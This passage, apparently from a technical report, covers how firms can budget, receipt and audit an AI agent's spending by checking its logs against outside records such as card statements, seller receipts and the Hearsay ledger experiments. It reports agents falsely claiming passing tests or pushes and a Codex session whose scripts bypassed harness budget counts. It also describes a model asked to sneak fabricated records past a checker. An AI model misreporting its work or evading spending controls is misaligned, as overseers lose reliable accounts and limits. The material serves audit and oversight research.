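The parent places a hold for each child's full budget when the child starts, and gets back whatever is left when the child finishes. Suppose the rent agent has $60 for model calls and gives $15 to each of three sub-agents, one for each city, which leaves $15 for its own use. The first sub-agent finishes after spending $9, so the other $6 returns and the rent agent has $21 available. If the second runs short, the rent agent can give it more without asking Ruth, because the total is still $60. If the third starts a helper, the helper's budget comes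 out of the third's own $15. The agents can't spend more than $60 in total, however many layers there are.

This arrangement can leave money idle. One city's budget may run out while another's has $10 left over. The alternative is a shared pool that every sub-agent draws from. A pool wastes less, but a single looping sub-agent can empty it and stop the others. A firm can combine the two by limiting how much each sub-agent may take from the pool.

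*Anatomy of an Agent Failure* recommends budgets at every level, including per agent, request, user and day. Every call then has to pass several checks, which should run as one indivisible operation. Otherwise a call might place a hold on the agent's budget and then fail the user's daily limit without releasing the hold.

The same post-mortem recommends a hard limit on how far agents can go on creating other agents, and alerts on unusual patterns as well as on amounts. One such pattern is 50 agents starting within five minutes, which it describes as always suspicious. That threshold is too strict for some systems, since the Codex user who compared two similar runs had more than 350 sub-agents in each. But a limit on the number of agents can stop a runaway process before the costs arrive, and a firm that needs 350 can raise the limit beforehand.

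These budgets don't limit calls that bypass the software keeping the count. For example, a cap in Codex's harness would have missed the calls from scripts that one session wrote for itself. The provider handles every call made with a key, whichever program sends it, so it is the best place for the last hard cap.

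## Receipts: who writes the proof

A provider that counts every call made with a key can also give the firm a record of those calls that the agent had no part in writing. The hotel's bill is useful on an expense report because the engineer didn't write it either. But she submits the bill to her employer herself, and altering it before she does has become much easier.

### Fake receipts in expense claims

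ICAEW (2025), a professional body for accountants, warns that free AI tools now let anyone produce convincing evidence of an expense in seconds.

AppZen, which sells software that checks expense claims, found that none of the fake receipts it caught in March 2025 came from AI, because people were still making them from templates. ICAEW, citing the Financial Times, puts AI's share at about 14% in September 2025, and by mid-May 2026 AppZen's figure was 70.8%. The headline of PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* overstates this, since the figure covers only documents that AppZen flagged as fraudulent. The figure is based on 1,471 receipts from 745 employees at 174 companies, who claimed $148,143 in total, or about $101 per receipt. Kunal Verma, AppZen's co-founder, calls this a pattern of claims kept small enough to fall below automatic approval thresholds.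 In Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*, he says fakes are still "an extremely small percentage of all receipts".

A survey for Emburse, another seller of expense software, makes the practice look far more common. *Four in Ten U.S. Employees Have Used AI to Generate Fake Expense* (2026) reports that 19% of US employees had used AI to invent a purchase, 15% to inflate a real one and 6% to replace a lost receipt, or about 40% in all. Atomik Research surveyed 1,000 US and 1,000 UK workers online in May 2026. *AI-Generated Receipts Are Here. Expense Controls Need to Catch Up* (2026) gives a combined figure of 34% for the two countries, which implies about 28% in the UK.

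The two companies' findings could both be right if most of these people did it once or twice, or if software misses most fakes. But both companies gain from alarm about fake receipts. Emburse's chief revenue officer calls AI-powered prevention and detection "the only effective defense", and AppZen's *AI-generated fake receipts* advertises the company's detection models.

An employer can avoid much of the problem by getting the record from someone other than the claimant. When an employee pays with a company card, the card issuer receives the charge from the seller's bank, not from the employee. The same applies to an agent. If the rent agent saves a PDF invoice in the firm's folder, the firm should treat it as part of the agent log until the seller confirms it. A language model can write an invoice as fluently as it writes a purpose, and it may do so by mistake, for example when it summarises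 a failed order.

More paperwork from the same source adds little proof. Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud* notes that a language model can create a long paper trail for a "ghost vendor", a supplier that doesn't exist.

### Outside records for each resource

Agents do leave records with outsiders, but the records differ in detail and speed.

| Record | What it shows | Level of detail | When it arrives |
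|---|---|---|---|
| Card issuer's record | A seller charged the firm's card | One total per purchase | Seconds for the authorisation, often days for the final amount |
| Seller's order record | What the seller sold, and on what terms | Each item | Usually at once |
| Model provider's invoice | Usage charged to an account | Totals by hour, day or month | Hours to weeks later |
| Token counts sent with a model's answer | The size of a call | One call | With the answer |
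| Authorization server's log | Which token it issued, to whom, with what scope | One token | At once |
| Storage service's access log | Which files somebody opened with a credential | One operation | Usually within minutes |
| x402 payment on a blockchain | Money moved between two wallets | One payment, or a total for many calls | Usually within seconds |

The $120 dataset purchase is the best documented. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) describes a card payment as a hold followed by the merchant's capture of the final amount. The card issuer records both, but neither record includes the licence terms or the automatic renewal. Those are in the seller's order confirmation, which the seller should send to the accounts department's mailbox as well as to the agent.

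For the 4,000 model calls, the firm can't easily get records that are both detailed and independent of the harness. The provider returns precise token counts with each answer, but the harness receives them and could change them before writing its log. The encrypted connection lets the harness verify that the counts came from the provider, but it leaves no evidence that would convince an auditor later. The provider's invoice reaches the firm separately, but it may combine all 4,000 calls in one line. A usage export, like the one that let the Codex developer trace the $453, can be more detailed.

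Two outside services can keep records of the storage credential. The authorization server can show that it issued a token at 10:00, limited to the rents folder, but it usually has no record of the 310 uses. The storage service records them if the right log is on. Cloud providers often leave logs of individual file reads off until the customer asks for them, and an agent with administrator rights might be able to turn them off again.

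Quota use is the hardest to prove afterwards because the provider's counter resets every hour. Unless the provider keeps the old figures, the firm has only its own record of them.

### x402: payment inside a web request

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, introduced x402 in May 2025, according to *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026). The protocol lets an agent pay for a web request with stablecoins and no account. Like the APEX experiment, it uses the web's "payment required" code:

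1. The agent asks for a page or some data, and the service replies with a price, a currency and a wallet address.
2. The agent repeats the request with a signed payment authorisation attached.
3. The service passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a company that checks payments and sends them to the blockchain.
4. If the check succeeds, the service prepares the answer.
5. The facilitator carries out the payment and gives the service a transaction number.
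6. The service sends the agent the answer.

TRM Labs, a blockchain analysis company, counted about 198.9 million x402 settlements since May 2025, worth $52.7 million in total and 26 cents on average. Every settled payment leaves a public entry that the agent can't alter, even though few sellers would issue a paper receipt for such a small amount.

The entry shows that one wallet paid another, but not what the payer bought or whether it arrived. Wang and colleagues tested 15 facilitators, which together handled 99% of x402 transactions, against eight security rules, and every facilitator broke at least one. Some flaws let a client receive data without paying, while others could leave a client with nothing after paying. The facilitators acknowledged the problems and made changes. But payment and delivery are still separate events, and a settled payment can't be reversed the way a card charge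 can.

x402's *Signed Offers & Receipts* describes an optional extension that lets a service sign its offer when it asks for payment and sign a receipt when it delivers. The offer contains the web address of the resource, the amount, the wallet to pay and an expiry time. The receipt contains the web address, the payer's wallet, the network and the time, but not the amount. By default, it also omits the transaction number for privacy.

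The standard software matches a receipt with an offer by checking that the web address, network and payer agree and that the service issued the receipt within the past hour. If the data seller raised its price from $90 to $120 and the rent agent bought from the same web address before and after the change, both receipts would fit both offers. A firm can look up the amount on the blockchain if the seller includes the transaction number, so a firm that wants usable records should ask for that number.

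The service also returns the receipt to the client, which here is the agent's own software. That software can't forge the seller's signature, but it can delete the receipt. A receipt in the agent's files is therefore good evidence of a delivery, but a missing receipt can't be taken as evidence that there was no delivery.

An unsigned payment response is weaker evidence than a signed receipt. Coinbase returns a success flag, the payer's address and the transaction. According to an individual draft submitted to the IETF, an auditor who has kept such a response can't validate it without contacting the facilitator. Anyone can still look up the transaction itself.

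*Hardening x402* (2026) explains that an x402 payment can also contain a description and a reason. The client writes the reason, so it is no more reliable than the purpose in the agent's log. But once the seller has a copy, the agent can't invent a better reason later. However, the seller and the facilitator may both keep whatever the agent wrote, including a tenant's name, because the protocol doesn't require them to delete it.

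Even a public blockchain doesn't always list each payment separately. Dune, a blockchain data company, describes sessions in MPP, a rival protocol from Stripe and the payments company Tempo. In a session, an agent authorises a spending limit once and then makes small payments without a blockchain transaction for each call. This is sensible for 4,000 calls at a cent each, but the firm then needs the service's own records to see the individual calls.

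### Where nobody writes a receipt

If the rent agent runs a script on the firm's own computer to remove duplicate listings, or edits a local spreadsheet, no outsider takes part, so there is no outside record.

Many tool servers don't provide independent receipts either. Agents often reach their tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server can belong to another company, but it can also be a small program that the harness starts on the same machine. If that program signs a record of each call, the record still comes from the agent's side, even though a separate program received the call.

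The provider of a flat-rate service is an outsider who could itemise what agents use, but it has little reason to. A firm that pays $200 a month for a subscription gets a one-line bill, however much its agents use the service. The provider probably counts usage to enforce its limits, but it may show the customer only the percentage of its limit used. The owner of a free public website may have a log of every visit but no reason to share it with the firm whose agent visited.

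A firm can partly fill these gaps by having staff who don't run the agent keep the records. For example, the database team could keep the database's log under a credential that neither the agent nor its operator holds. This is weaker than a seller's record, since both teams answer to the same management, but it would catch an agent that misreports its queries. For the script that removes duplicates, saving copies of the files before and after it runs is probably more useful than a signature.

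### Who signs

A digital signature shows whose key signed a text and that nobody has changed the text since. The signer uses a secret private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. But the text may already be false when it is signed. An agent that paid $120 can sign an entry for $12, and signatures on the entries it keeps can't show that it left one out.

Several projects produce signed records called receipts. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) compares seven of them and finds that most leave the signing key on the agent's side. For example, the agent signs the receipts for its own actions in the Agent Passport System, while the platform running the agent holds the key in Agent Receipts.

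*InterSAGE* (2026) puts the agent's private key in a protected part of the software, the kernel, so that the rest of the agent can't forge entries. The paper concludes from a valid signature that "the named agent did perform the recorded action". That conclusion is too strong, since the kernel could validly sign an entry for a $120 order that never reached the seller because the connection failed.

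Receipts are more trustworthy when the signer is further from the agent. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) offers a recorder that runs inside the agent's own process, but warns that the two share memory, so a hijacked agent might reach the signing key. For untrusted agents, it provides a separate proxy between the harness and the tool server. The proxy also hides its signing keys from the tool server. It records an unclear error as a call that ran but didn't succeed, so the agent can't use that call as proof that it finished the job.

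An operator can also sign records at a gateway that all the agent's requests pass through. Pipelock, Attested Intelligence and AgentROA work roughly like this, and Errico's AARM specification requires signatures that an auditor can verify offline. These records are useful when the agent is faulty, but less useful when the operator is at fault, for instance if it bills customers for agent work and wants to exaggerate the amount. AgentROA is designed to submit its records to a public log, which makes later changes hard to hide, but the operator still decides what to record.

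*CATP* (2026) signs a record of the decision to allow an action, and won't release the action if it can't save that record. The record would be strong evidence that the agent had permission to order the dataset. But *CATP* signs nothing after that record, so the signed evidence can't show whether the order went through.

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes AgentBound, which adds a second signature to the agent's own. A service checks each proposed action against the agent's delegated permissions, rules signed by its owner, and a description of what the action does on the receiving site, then applies the strictest result. In the paper's example, an advertising agent's token permits it to launch a campaign, but the owner's rules require a review, so a person must approve the launch. The agent signs the record first, and the service then signs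 the record, the agent's signature and the decision together.

An auditor can later retrieve the exact versions of the rules and rerun the decision, which most approval records don't allow. But the site where the campaign would run doesn't sign the record, so it proves only how AgentBound reached its decision, not what the site did. The proof also depends on AgentBound's keys staying secret and on the agent being unable to bypass the check. Kaul and colleagues have designed a benchmark but haven't yet reported results.

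| Signer | Examples | What a valid signature shows | Who could still write a false record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Agent Passport System | The agent's key signed this account | The agent, or whoever controls it |
| Harness or platform | Agent Receipts | The platform recorded this action | The operator, or an agent that gets hold of the key |
| Operator's gateway | Pipelock, AgentROA, Attested Intelligence | The gateway recorded this request | The operator |
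| Agent and governance service | AgentBound | Both keys signed this decision | Whoever controls both |
| Receiving service | Signet, x402's signed receipts, Sello | The service reports this call or delivery | The service |

In the last row, the signer is in the hotel's position. Figuera's comparison makes such records look rarer than they are. It scores Signet, a tool for MCP servers, as having no signature from the receiver, although the paper says Signet's servers sign responses with their own keys. The comparison also leaves out the signed receipts in x402 and AP2.

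### How Sello works

Sello, the protocol Figuera proposes in the same paper, differs mainly in what happens after the service signs. The service doesn't hand the receipt to the agent. It publishes the receipt where the agent's owner can find it, in a form that only the owner can read. For the rent file, the seller's side would work like this:

1. The firm creates a pair of encryption keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key can decrypt it.
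2. The token issuer puts the firm's public key in the agent's authorization token and signs the token as a JSON Web Signature (JWS), a standard format for signed data. If the agent swaps in a different key, the signature fails.
3. The agent sends its order and the token to the seller. The seller checks the issuer's signature and takes out the firm's key.
4. The seller fills or refuses the order, then writes a short record with the type of action, the result, the time, an identifier derived from the token, and SHA-256 hashes of the request and the response. SHA-256 is a standard way to compute a hash.
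5. The seller encrypts the record with the firm's key, using Hybrid Public Key Encryption (HPKE), a standard that combines public-key encryption with a faster method for the message itself.
6. The seller signs the encrypted record with its own private key. The signature method is Ed25519, a widely used algorithm, and the package format is COSE_Sign1, a compact container for data with one signature.
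7. The seller submits the package to a transparency log, a public list that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones.

The log is a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all entries into a single hash called the root, so changing any entry changes the root. Independent witnesses sign the root, which stops the log's operator from secretly replacing it. When the seller submits the package, the log returns an inclusion proof, a short set of hashes that anyone can use to check that the entry is in the tree.

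To retrieve the receipt, the firm computes the hash of the agent's token and looks up every log entry with that hash. It then checks the inclusion proof, finds the seller's public key in a signed registry of services, checks the seller's signature and decrypts the record. The result is the same even if the agent is offline or compromised by then.

Someone who steals the seller's signing key could write a receipt in June and date it May. Sello ignores the date inside the receipt and uses the time the log accepted it, so if the seller revoked the key on 1 June, the firm rejects the forgery.

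### Sello as a spending record

Sello's standard record has no price. The seller can add one in an optional field, and for expense purposes it should.

The hashes also limit what the firm can learn. Suppose the firm approved a single-user licence for $120, and the agent ordered the ten-user licence for $1,200. The firm can hash the approved order, see that the result doesn't match the hash in the receipt, and conclude that the agent ordered something else. But it can't tell what the agent ordered unless it gets the actual order from the agent or the seller.

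Receipts could be harder to find when agents delegate. If the rent agent exchanges its token for a new one before a buying agent places the order, the seller files the receipt under the new token's hash. The firm needs that hash to find the receipt, so the authorization server would have to keep the token or its hash. The firm must also trust whoever issues the tokens. An operator that issued its own tokens could put its own encryption key in them, and the firm would be unable to read the receipts.

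Processing time and data size are less of a problem. Figuera ran Sello on an ordinary Apple laptop, with a simulated log in place of a public one. In runs of 1,000 receipts, creating a receipt took a median of 0.454 milliseconds and checking one took 0.281. The slowest 1% took more than about 1.5 milliseconds to create and 1.0 to check. A complete package was 467 bytes, regardless of the order's size. For the rent job's 4,000 model calls, the provider would use about 1.8 seconds of processor time and publish just under 2 megabytes.

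A service that handles 1,000 calls a second would use nearly half a processor core on receipts. This is trivial if each call runs a large language model, but it might matter to a service that sells very cheap lookups. The tests also exclude the time to send receipts over a network to a real log. Figuera suggests sending them in the background so the agent doesn't have to wait. The firm would then see each receipt slightly later, and a crash before it reaches the log could lose it.

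### Missing receipts and dishonest services

Figuera acknowledges that if an agent avoids services that issue receipts, its Sello log will be empty, and the owner can't tell whether it did nothing or worked elsewhere. Figuera suggests that a few chosen services could send regular "heartbeat" receipts whether or not the agent calls them, so that a gap would point to interference. But the operator might block the heartbeats, and even if they all arrived, they wouldn't reveal a call to some other service.

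A more practical reply is to control which credentials the agent can use. If it has only Sello tokens, and every service that accepts them issues receipts, it can't spend the firm's money at those services without creating a receipt. This control fails if the agent can reach any other key. The Codex session's scripts used an ordinary API key from a file, and Sello would have produced no receipts because such a key doesn't contain an encryption key for the owner.

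A seller is independent of the agent, but it has an interest in the sale and could sign for a file it never delivered or help an operator invent a purchase. Figuera proposes comparing receipts from several services, since a real job usually leaves records with more than one. To check the dataset purchase, the firm could look for a charge from the card issuer and a new file in the storage service's log. This works well for purchases but less well for model calls, where the provider alone counts the tokens and sends the bill, so the firm can only compare the count with its own estimate.

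A service could also sign the same event twice. To prevent double counting, Sello treats receipts as one event if they have the same service, token, type of action, request and response, and fall within the same second. This rule could hide real spending. The accounting agent that ran up $50,000 made about four calls a second. If four identical calls got identical error messages, the owner would count one, even if the service had charged for all four. If the service gave each request a unique number, the owner could tell repeated calls from duplicate receipts.

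Outsiders can't read the receipts in the public log, but they can see which service signed each one and which receipts share a token. A competitor might learn how often an unnamed customer uses a particular data seller, and anyone who obtained the token could link that activity to the agent.

### Why a service would issue receipts

In the May 2026 draft, Figuera says that no service uses Sello and that none has a reason to start. The extra work is small, but a signed receipt gives customers evidence to use against the service in a dispute. Figuera suggests that regulation, payment systems or customers could change this.

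Figuera is referring to the EU's AI Act, which requires automatic logging for high-risk AI systems and makes the organisations that use them keep logs for six months. Those duties apply to the companies that build or use the AI system, so the law might lead some firms to ask for receipts, but it wouldn't oblige a data seller to provide them. A property firm's rent comparison may not count as high-risk at all.

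Payment systems look more promising because sellers would issue signed receipts if they couldn't get paid without them. x402 already sends its optional receipt in the same response as the paid data, so making it compulsory wouldn't need a separate system. A compulsory receipt would cover purchases but not calls made with the storage credential or under a flat-rate subscription, because those calls involve no individual payment.

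Figuera also thinks that services with receipts might charge more, if customers learn to value them. Human expense reports suggest that buyers could get receipts without paying extra. Hotels itemise their bills partly because business travellers need them to get reimbursed and would stay elsewhere if a hotel refused. A firm can't withhold reimbursement from an agent, but it can leave sellers that don't issue receipts off the agent's list of approved merchants. One property firm with a $120 order has little influence over a data seller, but a card company or a large marketplace that set the same condition for every agent purchase would have much more.

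## Checking the agent's log against other records

The rent agent's log shows $160 in spending, with $120 for the dataset and $40 for 4,000 model calls. But the card statement shows two charges of $120 from the data seller, and the model provider has billed 4,150 calls. At a cent a call, the job cost $281.50, $81.50 over the agent's $200 budget.

Someone had to compare the log with records other parties kept. Every entry in the log is accurate, so reading it more carefully wouldn't have helped. Accountants call this comparison reconciliation, and they do it in both directions because either record may lack something the other contains.

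### Orders, deliveries and invoices

Before a firm pays a supplier, its accounts staff often compare three documents, which Averkamp's *What is the three-way match?* lists as the purchase order, the receiving report and the supplier's invoice. The buyer prepares the first two. If a firm orders ten chairs, receives nine and gets a bill for ten, the order and the invoice agree, and only the receiving report shows that the firm shouldn't pay in full.

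Much of what agents buy is never physically delivered. Under Rockefeller University's *Two-Way and Three-Way Matches*, the finance office checks only the order against the invoice when it pays for services, gene sequencing data and "e-ware", because these have no receiving report. The property firm could still make a three-way match for the rent file. Grant 301 would serve as the order, the storage service's record of a new file as the receiving report, and the card charge as the invoice. The firm would notice the duplicate charge because it would find two charges for one grant and one file.

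### From the log to the receipts, and back

Auditors distinguish between occurrence (recorded transactions happened) and completeness (no transaction is missing). The PCAOB, the US regulator for auditors of public companies, lists them as separate assertions in its evidence standard, *AS 1105*, and each needs its own test. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2025), which covers audits of US federal agencies, gives examples of both tests. To test whether recorded expenses are real, an auditor picks amounts from the ledger and examines the invoices behind them. To test whether recorded revenue is complete, the auditor starts from an independent list, such as a log of shipments, and looks for each item in the ledger.

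The rent agent's log passes the first test but fails the second. The dataset entry has a matching card charge, and all 4,000 logged calls appear on the provider's bill, but another charge and 150 other calls have no entry in the log.

A clerk who checks expense reports mostly looks for a receipt behind each line, which makes sense for employees. An employee who invents a taxi ride gains money, but one who forgets to claim a ride loses it, so the employer has little reason to look for missing lines. An agent neither gains from an invented line nor loses from a missing one, but a missing line hides money the firm has already spent. A firm that only checks each line against its receipt will miss that spending. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, describes human auditors making a similar mistake by comparing recorded debts with invoices when they should have looked for debts the client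 hadn't recorded.

Comparing totals isn't enough, either. If the log had 150 calls that the provider never billed, and the bill had 150 calls missing from the log, both would come to $40.

The outside record also has to be genuine. Under the PCAOB standard, evidence from an independent source is generally more reliable than the company's own, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. Under a new paragraph, an auditor who is given electronic records that the company received from outsiders must find out how the company received and stored them, and must test either whether the company changed them or its controls over them. According to PCAOB's *Release No. 2025-004* (2025), this applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. A usage export that the agent downloaded would need the same checks, so it is simpler for the accounts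 staff to download it themselves.

They can also ask the seller directly. AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, part of Australia's auditing standards, notes that an outside party can confirm the terms of a deal or the absence of a side agreement. Asking the seller to list every order from the account in March would have turned up the duplicate.

### How a hash chain works

Many agent logs come with a hash chain, which makes later changes detectable. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorization service for agents, builds its log roughly like this:

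1. The software gives each entry a number.
2. It stores the previous entry's hash in the new entry. The first entry uses a fixed starting value.
3. It computes the new entry's own hash from that stored hash, the number and the contents.
4. To verify the log, a checker recomputes every hash from the beginning and reports the first one that doesn't match.

> hash of entry n = SHA-256(hash of entry n − 1, n, contents of entry n)

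If someone changes $120 to $12 in the rent agent's first entry, that entry's hash changes and no longer matches the copy in the second entry. Deleting an entry from the middle of the log also causes a mismatch.

Anyone who controls the whole log can get around this by recomputing all the later hashes. They can also cut entries off the end, because the first 3,000 entries of a 4,000-entry chain are still a valid chain. The software described in *BioFirewall* (2026), which screens AI agents' genome designs, therefore lets a checker supply an entry count and a latest hash stored elsewhere. Both should be stored outside the operator's control because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, an append-only log run by the operator still requires people to trust the operator.

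All this protects the log's integrity, meaning that the entries haven't changed since the software wrote them, but it doesn't establish that the log is complete. One of the two $120 orders never entered the rent agent's chain, so every hash is still correct. The entry numbers have no gap either, because the software numbers only the entries it writes.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) explicitly excludes completeness from the goals of its tamper-evident log, while *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) makes it the main goal. The latter's introduction notes that several published systems write audit records in the background or keep running when logging fails, and that completeness is hardest to maintain when a system is under stress. The remedy in its title is to allow no decision unless the record exists. This would help with crashes and full disks, but only for actions that pass through the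 component making the decisions.

### The Hearsay experiments

An agent's final report may not match its own log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares the two and describes an agent that reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to a remote server, but its log contained no push command. A firm can catch similar discrepancies in a spending report by recalculating the agent's totals from its log entries, provided the entries are right.

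In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) began by examining the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. They left out products without public code, such as Claude Code. None of the sixteen kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept their own append-only log, and the other thirteen had no such log. A language model made these judgements and had to quote a file and line for each one. A second vendor's model agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks and gave partial credit on the last.

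The experiments used five of these harnesses (aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent) and fourteen coding tasks. Eight tasks recreated faults from real incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of bug fixing. Each harness ran every task twice with Claude Sonnet 5 and twice with DeepSeek V4 Pro, for at most seven minutes per run. Three harnesses also ran every task twice with GPT-5.5, for a total of 364 runs.

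To test hash chains, Dai and colleagues added one to aider's record and made aider write false records as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply. In 14 others, it added a sentence the model never wrote, about a successful test. All 28 false records passed the hash chain's verification.

They then tested whether a careful reader could spot a false record. They made one change to a copy of each of 115 records from the Claude runs. They either removed an item (an omission), altered one, for example from a failed test to a passed one (a rewrite), or added something that never happened (a fabrication). Three models and a panel of people read the originals and the copies separately.

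| Reader | Altered records it called altered | Clean records it called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Claude did best overall. Gemini caught more alterations, but mainly by flagging records indiscriminately. The cases were difficult because the researchers had refined the changes until a strong model couldn't reliably tell the altered copy from the original when shown both. Newer models might notice more, but a well-made omission leaves few signs. When the researchers asked Claude directly whether aider's records were faithful, it flagged 7 of the 14 with a missing reply and 5 of 13 faithful ones, so it barely distinguished between them, but it caught all 14 added sentences.

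The readers also overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their citations that were corroborated. Much of the support they considered independent was the agent's own account. Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek still named the fault in a run correctly 91%, 74% and 81% of the time.

### A second writer

A second writer is a party outside the agent and its harness that keeps its own record of the same actions. Dai and colleagues built one that keeps a ledger of every message between the harness and the model, every process start and every file change. Software then compares this ledger with the harness's record. Entries missing from the harness's record are omissions, and entries found only there are fabrications or rewrites.

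For the GPT-5.5 runs, all the rules were fixed before any record existed. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations: 19 of 19 fabrications, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. It raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the 49%, because the readers saw different records. On the 115 pairs that the readers had judged, the software found 98 alterations, but it could also see the originals. On another 115 pairs, from the DeepSeek runs, it found 109 without seeing the originals. But it also flagged 37 of the clean records until the researchers added exceptions for text that harnesses legitimately write. The GPT-5.5 test is the most convincing of the three because it involved no such adjustments. People with a good outside record might do well too, but the researchers didn't ask anyone to look for alterations using the ledger.

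The ledger also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent accepts only one tool call at a time. When GPT-5.5 sent several at once, or used an argument SWE-agent didn't recognise, SWE-agent rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. The records of 19 of the 28 runs were missing tool calls the model had made, 37 of 412 in total, but nothing in the records suggested they were incomplete. SWE-agent hadn't carried out the missing calls, so in a spending log they would resemble declined purchases.

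The researchers gave a model the check's rules and asked it to get fabrications past the check. None of its 65 attempts with new text worked, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence did, because the software checked only whether the sentence appeared somewhere in the ledger. They fixed this by letting each ledger item match only once. Payment reconciliation needs the same rule, or both $120 charges on the card statement would match the single $120 entry in the log and the duplicate would go unnoticed.

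In another experiment, a harness changed failed test results to passes before they reached the model or the ledger, so the messages in the ledger were also false. The process log still contained the true results, which exposed all 11 cases.

The study covered only short coding tasks and a single operator, with no purchases. The ledger could probably have missed the rent agent's duplicate order, because a harness can retry an order without sending the model another message, and the sale happens on the seller's computers. The ledger also depends on the operator's honesty, because the operator could rewrite it. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the model provider's copies of all 708 calls matched the ledger exactly. In later runs with cline and opencode, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls, so this check was incomplete.

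### What a claim has to specify

"The agent stayed within budget" seems easy to check against a bank statement, but it leaves several things open. Does a charge in dispute count? Does a server that is still running? Zhao considers a claim about an agent auditable only if it specifies four things before anyone looks at the evidence:

1. the policy and its version
2. the actions and the period it covers
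3. the records needed to settle it, which must be obtainable, and who writes them
4. the rule for reaching a verdict.

Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is supported if the evidence shows that the records captured every relevant action and that each action complied. It is contradicted if the records establish even one violation. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

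An example from Zhao's invented firm shows why the third verdict is necessary. The firm requires prior approval for external emails with attachments. The agent's signed, hash-chained log lists three such emails and verifies correctly, but the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account. No grant matches the fourth email, but the auditor can't blame the agent without another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the program that sent it.

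A missing record can also make the verdict undecidable. For another email, the authorization server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration, so the auditor cannot tell whether the approval existed. The auditor reports the lost log as a separate failing.

Zhao also proves that an agent's log can never support such a claim on its own. As with approvals, the proof uses two histories that leave the same records. In one, the agent made only permitted purchases. In the other, it also made a forbidden purchase that it left out of its log and that no outside record covers. An auditor who declared the claim supported would be wrong in the second history. Signatures, hash chains and an outsider's copy of the latest hash don't change this, because the missing purchase alters none of the entries they protect.

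The proof assumes that the agent's side may omit actions but never invents them, and that outside records are accurate. Dai and colleagues' altered harness violated the first assumption. A log that may contain invented actions as well as omissions is even weaker evidence, so an auditor should base a finding against the agent on an outsider's record where possible.

### Reconciling the $200 job

A budget applies to a total, so Zhao's rule needs a small change:

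> contradicted: proven charges > budget
>
> supported: proven charges ≤ budget, and the records cover every way the agent could spend

A claim that an agent kept to its spending policy can be decided only if the firm specifies the policy, the spending covered, the records to check and which charges count. For the rent job, the agent may spend at most $200, and the claim covers every order and model call it makes for the job that day. The firm checks the claim against the card issuer's statement, the seller's order list and the model provider's usage export. It decides in advance that a charge counts if the agent placed the order.

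| | Agent's log | Outside records | Difference | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 1 order, $120.00 | 2 orders, $240.00 | $120.00 | Duplicate order, missing from the log |
| Model calls | 4,000 calls, $40.00 | 4,150 calls, $41.50 | $1.50 | Real calls, missing from the log |
| **Total** | **$160.00** | **$281.50** | **$121.50** | |

The seller's list shows two orders a minute apart. The first went through, but the connection timed out before the confirmation reached the agent. The harness tried again, and either it sent no idempotency key or the seller ignored the key. The log contains only the second order number because only the second confirmation arrived. The budget software kept one hold for both attempts, so it never counted the extra $120.

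The quota record helps explain the 150 calls. Between ten and eleven, the data team used all 10,000 of its permitted calls, and the invoice program made 6,000 of them. The rent agent can't have made more than 4,000 in that hour, so the other 150 must have come earlier or later. Suppose the provider's export shows them just after eleven, on a key that only this agent uses. In that case, the agent made them by reprocessing 150 listings after the harness closed the job's log.

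Two datasets and 4,000 calls already come to $280, which contradicts the claim that the agent stayed within budget. The 150 calls don't change this verdict.

If the seller had recorded one order and charged the card twice by mistake, the agent would have spent $161.50 under the firm's rule, and the seller would be responsible for the other $120. To support the claim, the firm would also have to show that the agent could not have used any other card or key.

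### Timing differences

Some differences between the agent's log and other records disappear if the firm waits. A card issuer may take days to settle a charge it authorised in seconds, and a provider may close its billing day at midnight UTC while the firm's log uses local time. Reconciling too early produces many harmless mismatches, but if the firm waits for the monthly bill, an agent could overspend for a month before the check catches it.

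It makes sense to reconcile the agent's log twice, first against card authorisations and call counts from a gateway, which arrive within minutes, and later against the final bills. In between, the firm should keep a dated list of unmatched items. An item still unmatched after the next statement is probably an error or an omission.

Accountants use a similar method at the end of a year. To find debts missing from the books, GAO suggests looking at payments made after the year ended and at invoices still unpaid. A debt belongs in that year's accounts only if the goods or services arrived before the year ended. For agents, a firm can check the first week of April for charges from March orders. This would also reveal servers that an agent started in March and were still running.

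### When the records share no identifier

The duplicate dataset was easy to find because the log contained one of the seller's two order numbers. Matching records is much less reliable without a shared number.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, measured how much damage this does. The study uses capture-recapture, a technique that biologists developed to count animals. In its simplest form, it estimates a total from two incomplete lists:

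> estimated total = (actions in the first log × actions in the second log) / actions in both

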